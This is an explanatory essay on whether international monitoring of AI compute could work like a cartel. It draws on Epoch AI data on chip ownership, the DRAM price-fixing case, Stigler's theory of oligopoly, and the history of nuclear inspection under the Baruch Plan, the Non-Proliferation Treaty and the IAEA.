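# Can international monitoring of AI compute avoid becoming a cartel?

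## What compute monitoring is, and when it would amount to a cartel

Compute is the computing power that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialised chips, thousands of which are housed in one data centre. Training is the process in which a model learns from data, and inference is the use of the finished model to do things like answer questions or write code. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes.

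Under several proposals, states or companies would jointly monitor compute by collecting information on where it is, who holds it and what they do with it. The usual motive is safety. A government that tells its companies to hold off from a dangerous training run will want to know that companies elsewhere are holding off too. Critics fear that this would protect the leading companies from rivals, or let a few states decide who may have the technology. Both views have some historical support. Inspectors have checked nuclear plants for decades to keep material out of weapons, and for much of that time exporting states have met to agree on whom they would refuse to supply. Current designs for AI monitoring borrow from both practices.

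### Why compute is easy to watch

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument for governing AI through its chips. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but compute differs from these in four respects.

Outsiders can detect AI compute. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, an example in the paper, draws more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling, and a site of that kind needs permits and a power allocation before it can open. The holder can exclude others from using the chips, if necessary by unplugging them, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. By contrast, a published algorithm can be copied freely, and nobody can recall it. Inspectors can also quantify compute, unlike talent, because chips come in countable units with known speeds. Very few companies supply compute.

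There is now some practical evidence on the first of these. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an ongoing survey, uses satellite images and permit records to cover 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, though the research group has no right to enter any building. Sites in China are evidently within reach too, since the group has estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

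More than half of the compute is still off that map, though, and satellites cannot show what the chips in a building are doing. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that most data centres mix AI with other work and that a determined builder could put one underground. Single chips are even harder to track, so estimates of smuggling are imprecise. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, counting each chip by its rated speed relative to an Nvidia H100.

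Monitoring also gets harder over time. Each year, better algorithms reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, and engineers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites. Some specialised models have never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took. Sastry and colleagues answer that the frontier keeps advancing, so the most capable models will probably still come from a few developers with enormous data centres. If they are right, a system built on compute will track the incumbents (companies and states already leading when the rules are made) fairly well but everyone else rather poorly.

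### Who owns the chips and who makes them

By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the total, equivalent to about five million H100s, while all Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and whatever Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI also estimates that, since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States, whoever owns it, and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

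The owners and users of AI chips are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all their compute. Both are frontier companies, meaning they build models at or near the highest current level of ability. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents in use at OpenAI, 1.58 million at Google DeepMind, 1.19 million at Anthropic, 1.0 million at Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. The margins of error are large, and the ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap. Together the five used about 6.1 million, less than a third of the world's total if Google's five million are a quarter of it.

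Renting compute matters for the cartel question because a rule that made cloud companies report on their customers would sometimes make a company report on its competitor. Google, for example, supplies much of Anthropic's compute and also runs its own AI laboratory, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains.

There are fewer companies further up the supply chain. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips that provide the large majority of AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Nvidia is the largest, and Sastry and colleagues put its share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at over 90 per cent, based on figures from 2021 to 2023. Google's own chips, which Broadcom ships, have since become a substantial second source, with about two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch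 AI estimates Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

Most chip designers do not manufacture their own chips. In 2020 one company, TSMC of Taiwan, had about 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced chips to other companies' orders. TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines that only ASML, of the Netherlands, builds. Anyone who wants to monitor where the chips go, or to organise a cartel, therefore has only a few companies to deal with.

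### From counting chips to deciding who gets them

People use "monitoring" to mean several distinct powers. Monitoring in the narrow sense only gathers facts, such as through a register of chips. Verification checks those facts against an agreed rule, well enough that it is likely to detect a breach. Restriction prevents certain activities, such as training a model above the compute threshold at which a rule begins to apply. Allocation decides who gets compute.

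Sastry and colleagues describe mechanisms along this whole range. At the mild end, cloud companies and developers report large training runs. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required this for runs above 10^26 FLOP. At the other end, a chip slows down or stops when its licence from a regulator expires, or it starts a large job only after several parties have approved it with cryptographic keys. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves on how many of these ideas are desirable, and they call multi-party approval speculative and fit only for extreme cases.

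A reporting duty by itself limits nobody's output, so it cannot be a cartel, but a cap with verification can be. The worry is that the first could easily lead to the second, because a government that sets up a register of chips for information already has most of what it would need to enforce a cap. Somebody would then have to grant exceptions to the cap, which is a way of allocating compute.

### A cartel in memory chips

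A cartel is an agreement among competitors to limit output or entry for their own gain, which they maintain by detecting and punishing members who break it. The chip industry had one when the makers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and servers, conspired to raise its price. The Oregon Department of Justice, which helped lead a multistate US investigation, dates the conspiracy from 1998 to 2002.

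*Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (US Department of Justice, 2005) describes how Samsung discussed DRAM prices for certain customers, including Dell, Apple and IBM, with its competitors between April 1999 and June 2002. Samsung agreed on price levels, quoted prices to match, and exchanged information on its sales "for the purpose of monitoring and enforcing adherence to the agreed-upon prices". Hynix and Infineon also pleaded guilty, and four Infineon managers went to prison for several months each. The European Commission issued its own decision against ten producers, with fines of about 331 million euros (*Antitrust*, 2010). Micron was one of the ten but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

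Two details carry over to AI. First, the companies did not trust one another to keep the agreement, even though keeping it would make them a great deal of money, so they built a small monitoring system from their own sales data. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, Toshiba, Etc Fined For Price Fixing*, drawing on the European findings, describes it as a network of contacts that shared secret company information. Second, a member could confess to an outside authority with the power to punish the rest.

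### How quickly cheating has to come to light

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964), a paper on markets with few sellers, explains why a cartel needs to monitor its members. A member who secretly breaks the agreement earns more than one who keeps it, because a small hidden discount brings in the other members' customers while they hold their prices up. Each member knows that the others could do the same, so the agreement lasts only if cheating is detected. A cartel that detects cheating slowly has to settle for prices not much above the competitive level, so that members have little to gain by cheating.

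Detecting cheating relies mostly on inference. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares it to a game of dice. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may just be unlucky, but after 400 losses in 1,000 rounds, the player will conclude that the die is loaded. A seller who loses customers must similarly judge whether the cause is bad luck or a cheating rival. An inspector who sees a data centre draw more power than usual would have to decide whether the cause is a hidden training run or a busy month.

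Cartel members can avoid the guesswork by fixing each member's share of the market and inspecting output. Stigler writes that this removes the incentive to cut prices in secret. He calls it "the ideal method of enforcement" wherever inspection is cheap and effective, and notes that legal cartels use it widely. If compute monitoring worked as its designers hope, it would be a cheap and effective way to inspect a large part of what an AI company needs to produce anything.

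A little algebra shows how much depends on how quickly cheating is detected. *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2005) models a market in which the same companies compete period after period. Suppose each company earns *C* per period while all comply. A company that cheats earns a larger sum, *D*, in each of the *k* periods it takes the others to find out. The agreement then ends, and every company earns *N* per period, which is less than *C*. Money received one period later is worth a fraction *d* of the same amount now.

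Compliance for ever is worth *C* + *dC* + *d*²*C* and so on, which adds up to

C / (1 − d).

Cheating brings *D* for *k* periods and *N* from then on:

D(1 − dᵏ) / (1 − d) + dᵏN / (1 − d).

The agreement holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) leaves C ≥ D − dᵏ(D − N), and therefore

dᵏ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

The right side is the gain from cheating as a share of everything the cheat would lose if discovered. The left side shrinks with every period of delay. If *C* = 10, *D* = 18, *N* = 4 and *d* = 0.9, the right side is 8/14, or about 0.571, and compliance is worth 100.

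| Periods until detection | dᵏ | Value of cheating | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 54.0 | yes |
| 3 | 0.729 | 77.9 | yes |
| 5 | 0.590 | 97.3 | yes |
| 6 | 0.531 | 105.6 | no |

A sixth period of secrecy would break the agreement. Members who are more patient can take longer to find a cheat. They have two periods with *d* = 0.8 and ten with *d* = 0.95. Overgaard and Møllgaard also treat the case in which the others have a fixed chance of catching a breach at once and otherwise miss it. With the payoffs above and *d* = 0.9, a chance of about 15 per cent in each period is enough to sustain the agreement.

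The derivation is the same whatever the members have agreed to hold back, and whatever their reasons. If *C* is the value to a state of a world in which everyone avoids reckless training runs, *D* is the value of racing ahead in secret and *N* is the value of an open race, the same inequality determines whether a safety agreement survives. Better verification makes deeper restraint possible whether that restraint protects the public or protects profits, which is the central difficulty with any joint monitoring of compute.

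The model probably makes an AI agreement look easier to sustain than it would be. It assumes that a developer caught cheating falls back to the same *N* as everybody else, but one that has secretly trained a much stronger model may well keep its lead. If it went on earning 8 instead of 4 after discovery, the right side of the condition would rise to 0.8, and the others would have to catch it within two periods instead of five. Safety agreements may therefore need faster and more intrusive inspection than a price cartel does, which would make the inspection system even more useful to anyone who wanted a cartel.

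The effect of a compute cap also depends on what inspectors can see. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training, and the other half to serve users. Inspectors who could tell these uses apart could limit training without limiting sales. If they could only count chips, a cap would also limit how much AI the companies sell, which is the kind of limit on output that worries economists.

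Even a perfect monitoring system would not create a cartel by itself. As Overgaard and Møllgaard point out, the condition shows only that collusion can last once it has begun; the companies first have to reach an understanding, which usually takes talk about future plans. A regular meeting at which companies discuss their next training runs could allow them to reach one.

### Companies and states

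When the members are states rather than companies, the closer comparison is a supplier club, a group of states that control a technology and agree on who may buy it. Such a club may not be seeking profit. Its members often give up sales to keep a technology away from someone, and their own companies can lose business as a result. A cartel of chip makers would be unlikely to choose that outcome. For example, Epoch AI reports that after the United States tightened its controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, official exports to China paused and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute there.

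Company cartels and groups of governments also answer to different authorities. Antitrust law, which critics have invoked against the AI companies' 2026 plan to slow down together, gives a cheated customer or a disloyal member a legal way to act against a cartel, as Micron's case showed. No comparable prosecutor has authority over a group of governments. A state left out of a club can complain, bargain or build its own supply. The two forms can overlap, because a company that cannot lawfully agree with its rivals to keep newcomers out may get the same result from a rule its government negotiates.

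### Four routes to a closed market

A monitoring system can end up working like a cartel even if nobody intends it to. The evidence on how this could happen is thin because no international system of this kind has run yet, so much of what follows is reasoning from how the rules would operate.

Compliance has fixed costs. Suppose that security staff, reports and inspections cost any developer 10 million dollars a year. That would be 0.02 percent of the roughly 50 billion dollars OpenAI has committed to compute in 2026, but a tenth of the budget of a company that spends 100 million. The obvious remedy is to exempt small developers. Sastry and colleagues argue that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP does this, because a run of that size cost at least 100 million dollars at cloud prices in early 2024, more than any university laboratory or start-up could afford. As prices fall, a threshold that spares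 newcomers today may cover a large part of the industry within some years, so they want regulators to review thresholds at least once a year.

Thresholds can also freeze the existing ranking, depending on how the parties draw them. A cap above the largest model anyone has trained mostly hurts the leader, since rivals can still catch up. But if the leader has a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, and the parties ban new runs above 10^26 while letting existing models stay in use, the leader keeps a product that nobody else may match. Quotas in proportion to present holdings would preserve the ranking even more effectively. They amount to fixed market shares with inspection of output, the arrangement that Stigler thought best for a cartel.

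Monitoring could also leak commercial secrets. A rival that learns how much compute went into a model can work out what it would cost to build an equal one, and according to Sastry and colleagues, only a few employees know some of the details that regulators might ask for. A leak harms the company that reported honestly, but regular sharing among members may be worse for the public. If every member learns what the others are training, they have the equivalent of the DRAM makers' sales data. Sharing less detailed information reduces this risk. Overgaard and Møllgaard note that industry totals serve many honest purposes and give companies less to coordinate on than figures for each firm. Some technical designs would go further and show the inspector only whether a developer complied.

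The most direct route to a cartel is control of admission or supply. Whoever decides which companies may buy advanced chips, or must sign off on large training runs, can keep a competitor out without mentioning competition. Sastry and colleagues note that requiring several parties to approve a run keeps a lone actor from doing something reckless, but gives every party with a veto enormous power. They also warn of regulatory capture, in which the companies or states that a body should oversee, or its strongest member, come to control it. Those who are shut out have a strong incentive to build their own supply, which somewhat limits this power, but Huawei's present output is still far from enough to impose that limit.

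### Telling a legitimate restriction from a cartel

Many lawful rules restrict output. Few people would call a fishing quota a cartel, even though it may raise the price of fish and benefit boats that already have a licence. Its purpose is to conserve fish stocks, the public shares in the gain, and a skipper who loses a licence can go to court.

Purpose alone is a weak test for AI. Every party to an agreement will say that it is about safety, and many will mean it, but even a party that sincerely believes in the danger can back a rule that happens to favour it. Who gains is a better test. If the members give up something they could otherwise have had, such as a larger model or a profitable market, the restriction looks less like a cartel than if only outsiders lose out. The ability to contest decisions probably matters most over time, since it is the only one of the three that can correct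 mistakes in the others. Sastry and colleagues list safeguards that domestic regulators could use: public consultation on rules, review by courts, protection for whistle-blowers, independent inspectors within the regulator and published reports. An international body would have to find substitutes for most of them.

Six questions bring these tests to bear on any particular system, old or new.

1. Who makes the rules? Incumbents know most about the technology and have the most to gain from how the rules turn out.
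2. Whom do the inspectors inspect? Members who accept inspection themselves are in a different position from members who only inspect others.
3. Who sees the data? A report to an independent inspector, a report to rival companies and a published report have very different effects, and publication is not always the safe choice. Stigler observed that sealed bids, opened in public, are an ideal way for a cartel to catch a price-cutter.
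4. Who gets the technology? Some designs contain an access guarantee, a promise that those who accept inspection will be able to obtain the technology or its benefits. It is worth asking who can withhold them.
5. How do newcomers enter? This covers a new company that wants to train a large model and a state that wants to join, and it includes what each must pay or give up first.
6. How can anyone contest a decision, or end the system? An applicant needs someone other than the members to appeal to, and a restriction without an expiry date or a regular review can easily outlive the danger that justified it.

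## Nuclear inspections, from the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most people who imagine an international check on AI use nuclear inspection as their model, and most of the complaints critics now make about compute monitoring came up in the first 25 years of nuclear inspection. That history began in 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to hand them over to an international authority.

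### An offer to give up the bomb

The plan took shape in a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which relied on the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other outside experts. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the experts assumed that inspecting national plants would never be enough. They wanted a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own all the raw material for bombs and to run every activity with a military use. States could keep power stations and research laboratories, under licence and with fuel that the Authority had supposedly made useless for weapons. (No such treatment exists, though people believed in it at the time.)

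The experts also planned for the Authority to spread its plants over several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would end up with most of them if the arrangement broke down. AI compute has no such balance, since most of it is in the United States.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, made it more hawkish and friendlier to business. He returned mining and refining to private companies and kept international control for the dangerous activities. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The plan would take effect in stages, starting with a survey of Soviet resources and ending with the United States giving up its bombs.

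### Why Moscow saw a monopoly

A state cannot take back information once it has revealed it. In the opening stage of the Baruch Plan, Soviet officials would have shown foreigners what they had, three years before they had a bomb of their own, while the United States disclosed nothing comparable. If the United States then lost interest, it would still have its arsenal and would know much more about its rival. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Americans could abandon the process partway and lose little.

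Even if the plan had been fully carried out, the problem would have remained, because American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb and the rules would have barred Soviet scientists from learning. Giving up the veto would have made this worse for Moscow, since the United States could usually count on a majority at the United Nations then.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered within days. He proposed that all states ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. He also suggested two UN committees, one to organise the exchange of scientific information and the other to see that states kept the agreement. Gromyko, like Baruch, was asking the other side to make the irreversible concession first. The United States would have lost its entire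 advantage in three months, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any response to cheating.

In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union had both continued their bomb programmes during the negotiations, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

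The stages alone don't explain the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe think that several causes would each have been enough to make the talks fail, and that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. They also warn that historians know much less about the Soviet side. They conclude more generally that radical schemes for control can win official support when a technology is frightening enough, but that some of this support will be shallow or cynical.

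They note a difference that would make an AI version of the problem harder. A country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but nobody has yet identified a level at which more capable AI stops being useful, so a leader who stops early may give up more. The order of steps would matter as much as it did in 1946. If a compute agreement began with a register of every country's chips and left limits on the leading companies for later, the countries that were behind would have the same reason to refuse that Moscow had.

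### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, dropped the idea of international ownership. States kept their own plants, and most accepted inspection. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons.

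Three articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty contain its bargain. Under Article III, members without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work. These safeguards are inspections and accounting to check that material does not go to weapons. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members that can share equipment and knowledge to do so. This is an access guarantee, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an AI counterpart to the treaty based on a similar exchange, with advanced chips as the reward. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

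Only Article III provided for inspectors. Articles IV and VI deliberately set no timetable and appointed no one to judge compliance. When Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki, asked in May 1967 for a commitment to disarm, the chief American negotiator, William Foster, replied that a treaty containing one would never come about (Purnell, 1967, *Memorandum of Conversation*). The non-nuclear states eventually got Article VI instead. The promise in Article IV also proved open to interpretation. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the exporting states began to withhold some technology even from countries that accepted inspection.

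Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) criticises the popular account in which the Non-Proliferation Treaty rests equally on sharing technology, stopping proliferation and disarming. That account obscures a conflict between two of the negotiators' aims: ending nuclear competition and preventing "catalytic wars", in which a small nuclear power draws in the large ones. In the late 1950s, experts worried most about the transfer of American weapons to West Germany and other allies, so West Germans had reason to suspect that the treaty was partly about them.

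### How inspectors count nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in Vienna in 1957, carries out the inspections. Its benchmark is the "significant quantity", roughly enough material to make a bomb, allowing for losses during production. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 per cent uranium-235).

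The IAEA also sets deadlines for detection, based on how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon. It aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of plutonium in spent reactor fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. Inspectors, like the members of a price cartel, have to detect cheating before the cheater benefits from it.

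Each state first declares its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Operators keep accounts for each "material balance area", a plant or part of one that material enters and leaves only at measured points. From time to time they take stock, and inspectors check the records against measurements of their own. Whatever does not add up is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

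MUF = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

If a plant starts with 200 kg of nuclear material, receives 50 kg, ships 60 kg and has 188 kg in stock at the end, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg. The difference may be due to theft, or to dust in the pipes and imperfect scales.

In a large plant this uncertainty is a serious problem. Suppose a factory that extracts plutonium from spent fuel handles 8,000 kg a year, and that the standard error of its accounts is 1 per cent of this, or 80 kg. If the inspectors want no more than a 5 per cent chance of accusing an honest operator, they can raise the alarm only when the shortfall exceeds 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg. To catch a real theft 95 times in 100, the amount stolen has to be another 1.645 standard errors higher. So they can reliably detect a loss of only

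2 × 1.645 × 80 ≈ 263 kg,

which is 33 significant quantities. Taking stock every month would bring the figure down to about 22 kg a month, if the errors in one month were independent of those in the next. In practice some of them would not be, because a badly calibrated scale stays wrong.

The IAEA therefore adds seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras, which film places where material could leave. These work best with things that inspectors can count. Power reactors use fuel in large numbered assemblies, so inspectors mostly count them and review the film. Counting AI chips would be similar, but working out what they have computed would be more like inspecting the plutonium factory, where there is nearly always a possible innocent explanation for what inspectors find.

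### The fear for industrial secrets

Inspection worried countries that had advanced civil industries but no bombs. In February 1967, the American embassy thought "raging" was a fair word for the argument in West Germany, according to *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967), a paper from the State Department's intelligence bureau.

Several German members of parliament and scientists feared that inspectors from communist countries would steal industrial secrets. Werner Marx, a defence specialist in the governing Christian Democratic party, thought Moscow might also obstruct German research by claiming that civil projects had a military purpose. Even supporters of the treaty, such as Foreign Minister Willy Brandt, wanted assurance that the technological gap between nuclear and non-nuclear countries would not widen, because weapons research might give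 the nuclear powers useful civil technology. Experts disagreed about this last risk. Karl Wirtz, who worked on reactors, told a cabinet committee that German research would not suffer much, which apparently relieved most of the ministers. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told Christian Democratic members of parliament that the draft would harm both industry and science.

Japan had similar concerns. Miki told Foster that nuclear and non-nuclear countries should face the same inspection procedures. He pointed out that Japan imported more than 100 million tons of oil a year, and he wanted to be sure that inspections would not hold back its nuclear research. Foster said he had tried hard to persuade the Soviet Union to accept inspectors on its own territory, but that it remained "violently opposed".

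American officials doubted that West Germany's real concern was its industry. Hughes thought its strongest objections were political and military, above all that it would rank permanently below Britain and France. In April, Hughes (1967) went further in *Has West Germany Decided to Try to Scuttle the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, suspecting that the government was trying to kill the treaty without taking the blame. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), a briefing for President Johnson's trip to Konrad Adenauer's funeral, traced every German difficulty with the treaty to an unspoken reluctance to give up atomic military power for good.

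These officials wanted the treaty, so they had an interest in discounting objections to it. Other evidence suggests the industrial worry was real. In a cable to Australia's Department of External Affairs, a diplomat reported that a German official had contradicted his own ambassador, who had called espionage a dead issue. The official said that companies that made and processed nuclear fuel still regarded it as a major concern. Both accounts are probably right, and the real commercial fear was also a more respectable reason to object than resentment over status. Confidentiality rules can therefore meet only part of such objections today, because they can protect a company's designs but don't address a country's resentment of its rank.

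### What the objectors obtained

At first, Western officials replied informally that a country could reject any individual inspector. They also suggested that inspectors from Euratom, the European Community's own nuclear agency, might carry out the inspections for a transition period. The negotiators changed the treaty's preamble to favour instruments at selected points in a plant, and Foster presented this change as an answer to the espionage problem.

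The detailed protections came in 1970 and 1971, when IAEA members negotiated the standard inspection agreement known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

| Worry | Answer in the standard agreement |
|---|---|
| Inspectors learn trade secrets | The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and must protect any commercial secrets it learns |
| Blueprints leave the country | Inspectors can examine sensitive designs on the state's own premises |
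| Inspectors roam through the plant | Routine access covers only agreed "strategic points" |
| A process is too sensitive to show | The state can request a separate accounting area around it, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out |
| A rival plants a spy | The state must consent to each inspector |
| Inspections disrupt the business | The agreement caps the number of inspection days |

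The cap on inspections of an ordinary reactor is equivalent to 50 inspector-days a year. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the cap is 30 × √*E* days, but never less than 450. *E* is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms" (for plutonium, its weight). A plutonium plant with 400 kg could face up to 600 days, and one with 1,600 kg up to 1,200. The cap only doubles when the material quadruples, so the maximum burden per kilogram falls with size. A compute agreement that copied this formula would favour big developers in the same way.

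*West Germany's Diplomatic Actions* (Tsuzaki 2014) shows that Bonn treated an agreement between the IAEA and Euratom as a precondition for ratifying the treaty. Under the agreement the two agencies signed in 1973, Euratom kept its own inspectors and the IAEA checked their findings. Japan then insisted on treatment as favourable as Euratom's before it ratified in 1976. Countries with large industries could delay ratification until they had the terms they wanted, while smaller ones generally accepted the standard text.

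The protections seem to have worked. The German and Japanese nuclear industries grew quickly under inspection, and no IAEA inspector is publicly known to have committed a major theft of industrial secrets. The most damaging known leak from Europe's enrichment industry came from an employee, Abdul Qadeer Khan. He worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the 1970s and took designs for uranium-enrichment centrifuges home to Pakistan.

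But the limits that protected companies also restricted what inspectors could see. Inspectors largely checked declared material at agreed points, and after the 1991 Gulf War the world learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected nuclear activities. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that more than 140 states have since brought into force. These states must declare much more, including uranium mines and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take environmental samples to look for traces of secret work. Companies can still shield sensitive equipment from view if inspectors can get their answer another way.

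Monitoring of AI would probably face the same trade-off sooner, because the secrets are worth more. An agreement that let inspectors see only registered data centres would be easy for companies to accept, but it would miss the hidden sites that people worry about.

### Inspections in the nuclear-weapon states

To answer the charge of discrimination, President Johnson offered on 2 December 1967 to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA, except those "with direct national security significance". Britain made a matching offer that month. Carter (1978), in *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate*, explained that the treaty did not oblige the United States to accept inspections, but Johnson wanted to show that they would put no country at a commercial disadvantage. The American agreement took effect in 1980, 13 years after the offer. France, the Soviet Union and China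 later signed narrower agreements, and diplomats call all five voluntary-offer agreements.

These agreements let the IAEA inspect but do not require it to. The American government lists the eligible plants, and the IAEA chooses which to inspect, usually very few. *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Hibbs 2013) reports that inspections in the five states had been "extremely limited" for nearly half a century, mainly because they cost money and add little. A country that already has bombs does not need to divert fuel from a power station to get one. Brookhaven National Laboratory, an American research centre, estimated in 1996 that covering about 875 sites in the five states plus India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year, when the IAEA was using 8,200 a year worldwide.

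Most of the exceptions came about because someone with leverage asked for them. The United States paid the IAEA to verify the dilution of some weapons-grade uranium. Russia required inspections at an enrichment plant it supplied to China. Some customers that shipped spent fuel to France and Britain for reprocessing wrote inspections of the recovered plutonium into their contracts.

So the offers did little to even out the burden. They removed an objection of principle, since inspectors could in theory visit an American fuel company as well as a German one, but in practice they inspected the German company and usually not the American one. The growth of German and Japanese industry suggests that neither lost much business as a result. Non-nuclear states have still kept asking for wider inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states, and the treaty's members endorsed the idea in 2010, provided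 money was available.

The case for inspecting the leaders would be much stronger in AI than it is for nuclear weapons. Hibbs notes that safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states would become indisputably valuable if those states agreed to stop making material for bombs, because inspectors would then have a promise to check. A cap on training runs would be such a promise, and the leading companies and countries would be the most able to break it. If they exempted themselves from inspection, they could not claim, as the nuclear powers can, that inspecting them would waste money.

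### Who runs the IAEA

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members, chosen by a formula that favours technically advanced states. Each year the outgoing Board names the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced state in each region not represented among those ten. In practice, this fills 13 seats. All member states elect the other 22, with places reserved for each region.

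The formula gives incumbents lasting seats, but it is based on nuclear technology in general, including uranium production. Germany, Japan and Canada have therefore sat alongside the nuclear powers for decades, and the states that accept full inspection easily outnumber the five that do not. No state has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, and the budget needs two thirds. This protects against capture fairly well, and certainly better than a board made up only of the leading countries would. It might work less well for AI, where two of the ten most advanced countries are far ahead of the rest.

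The strongest states also have influence through funding and enforcement. As the costs of inspection rose, the IAEA came to rely on voluntary contributions from a handful of rich countries, led by the United States, and one governor complained in 2013 that this threatened its impartiality. When the Board finds a state in breach, it reports the case to the Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states are the permanent members and each can veto any action. Baruch had wanted to abolish this veto, which lets a government with a friend among the five escape punishment even if the inspectors have done everything right.

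### Two classes of state

Wilhelm Grewe, the West German ambassador to NATO, said in 1967 that the treaty would institutionalise inequality among the main European countries. He argued that West Germany had put up with its lower rank only because it hoped this was temporary. Johnson (1967), in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, replied that the issue was now whether countries would stop "a bad situation from becoming worse", and no longer whether some had the weapons and others did not.

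Grewe's description was accurate. The 1967 cut-off date has never changed, and none of the five has disarmed. Each of them can also veto amendments to the treaty, though so can every other treaty member on the IAEA Board.

The defence of the treaty is that nuclear weapons have spread less than expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today: the original five, together with India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them before joining. It is hard to know how much of this the treaty achieved. Kennedy was guessing, bombs are expensive, and the United States protected its allies. West Germany had already renounced making nuclear weapons in 1954. Still, inspection gives a country some assurance that its neighbour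 is not secretly building a bomb, which matters most to countries that have no bomb themselves. Unlike a cartel's customers, those countries therefore got something real from the arrangement.

The negotiators also disagreed about how long the treaty should last. West Germany objected to unlimited duration, and some proposed five or ten years. Secretary of State Dean Rusk answered that on the first day of the sixth year every potential nuclear power would be ready with a weapon, for fear that its neighbours were too. The negotiators settled on 25 years, after which the members would decide on an extension. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, and the non-nuclear states lost their best chance to make renewal depend on disarmament. Rusk's warning is fair, because expiry dates protect against a permanent hierarchy but can start a race as the deadline approaches. A review that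 can change the terms without ending the restriction avoids some of that danger, provided the strongest members cannot ignore it.

### Easier terms for Saudi Arabia

In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 30-year agreement on civil nuclear power, and President Trump sent it to Congress in August. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) notes that under most such American agreements, the partner is expected to adopt the Additional Protocol. Saudi Arabia has not adopted it, and the new agreement would not require it to.

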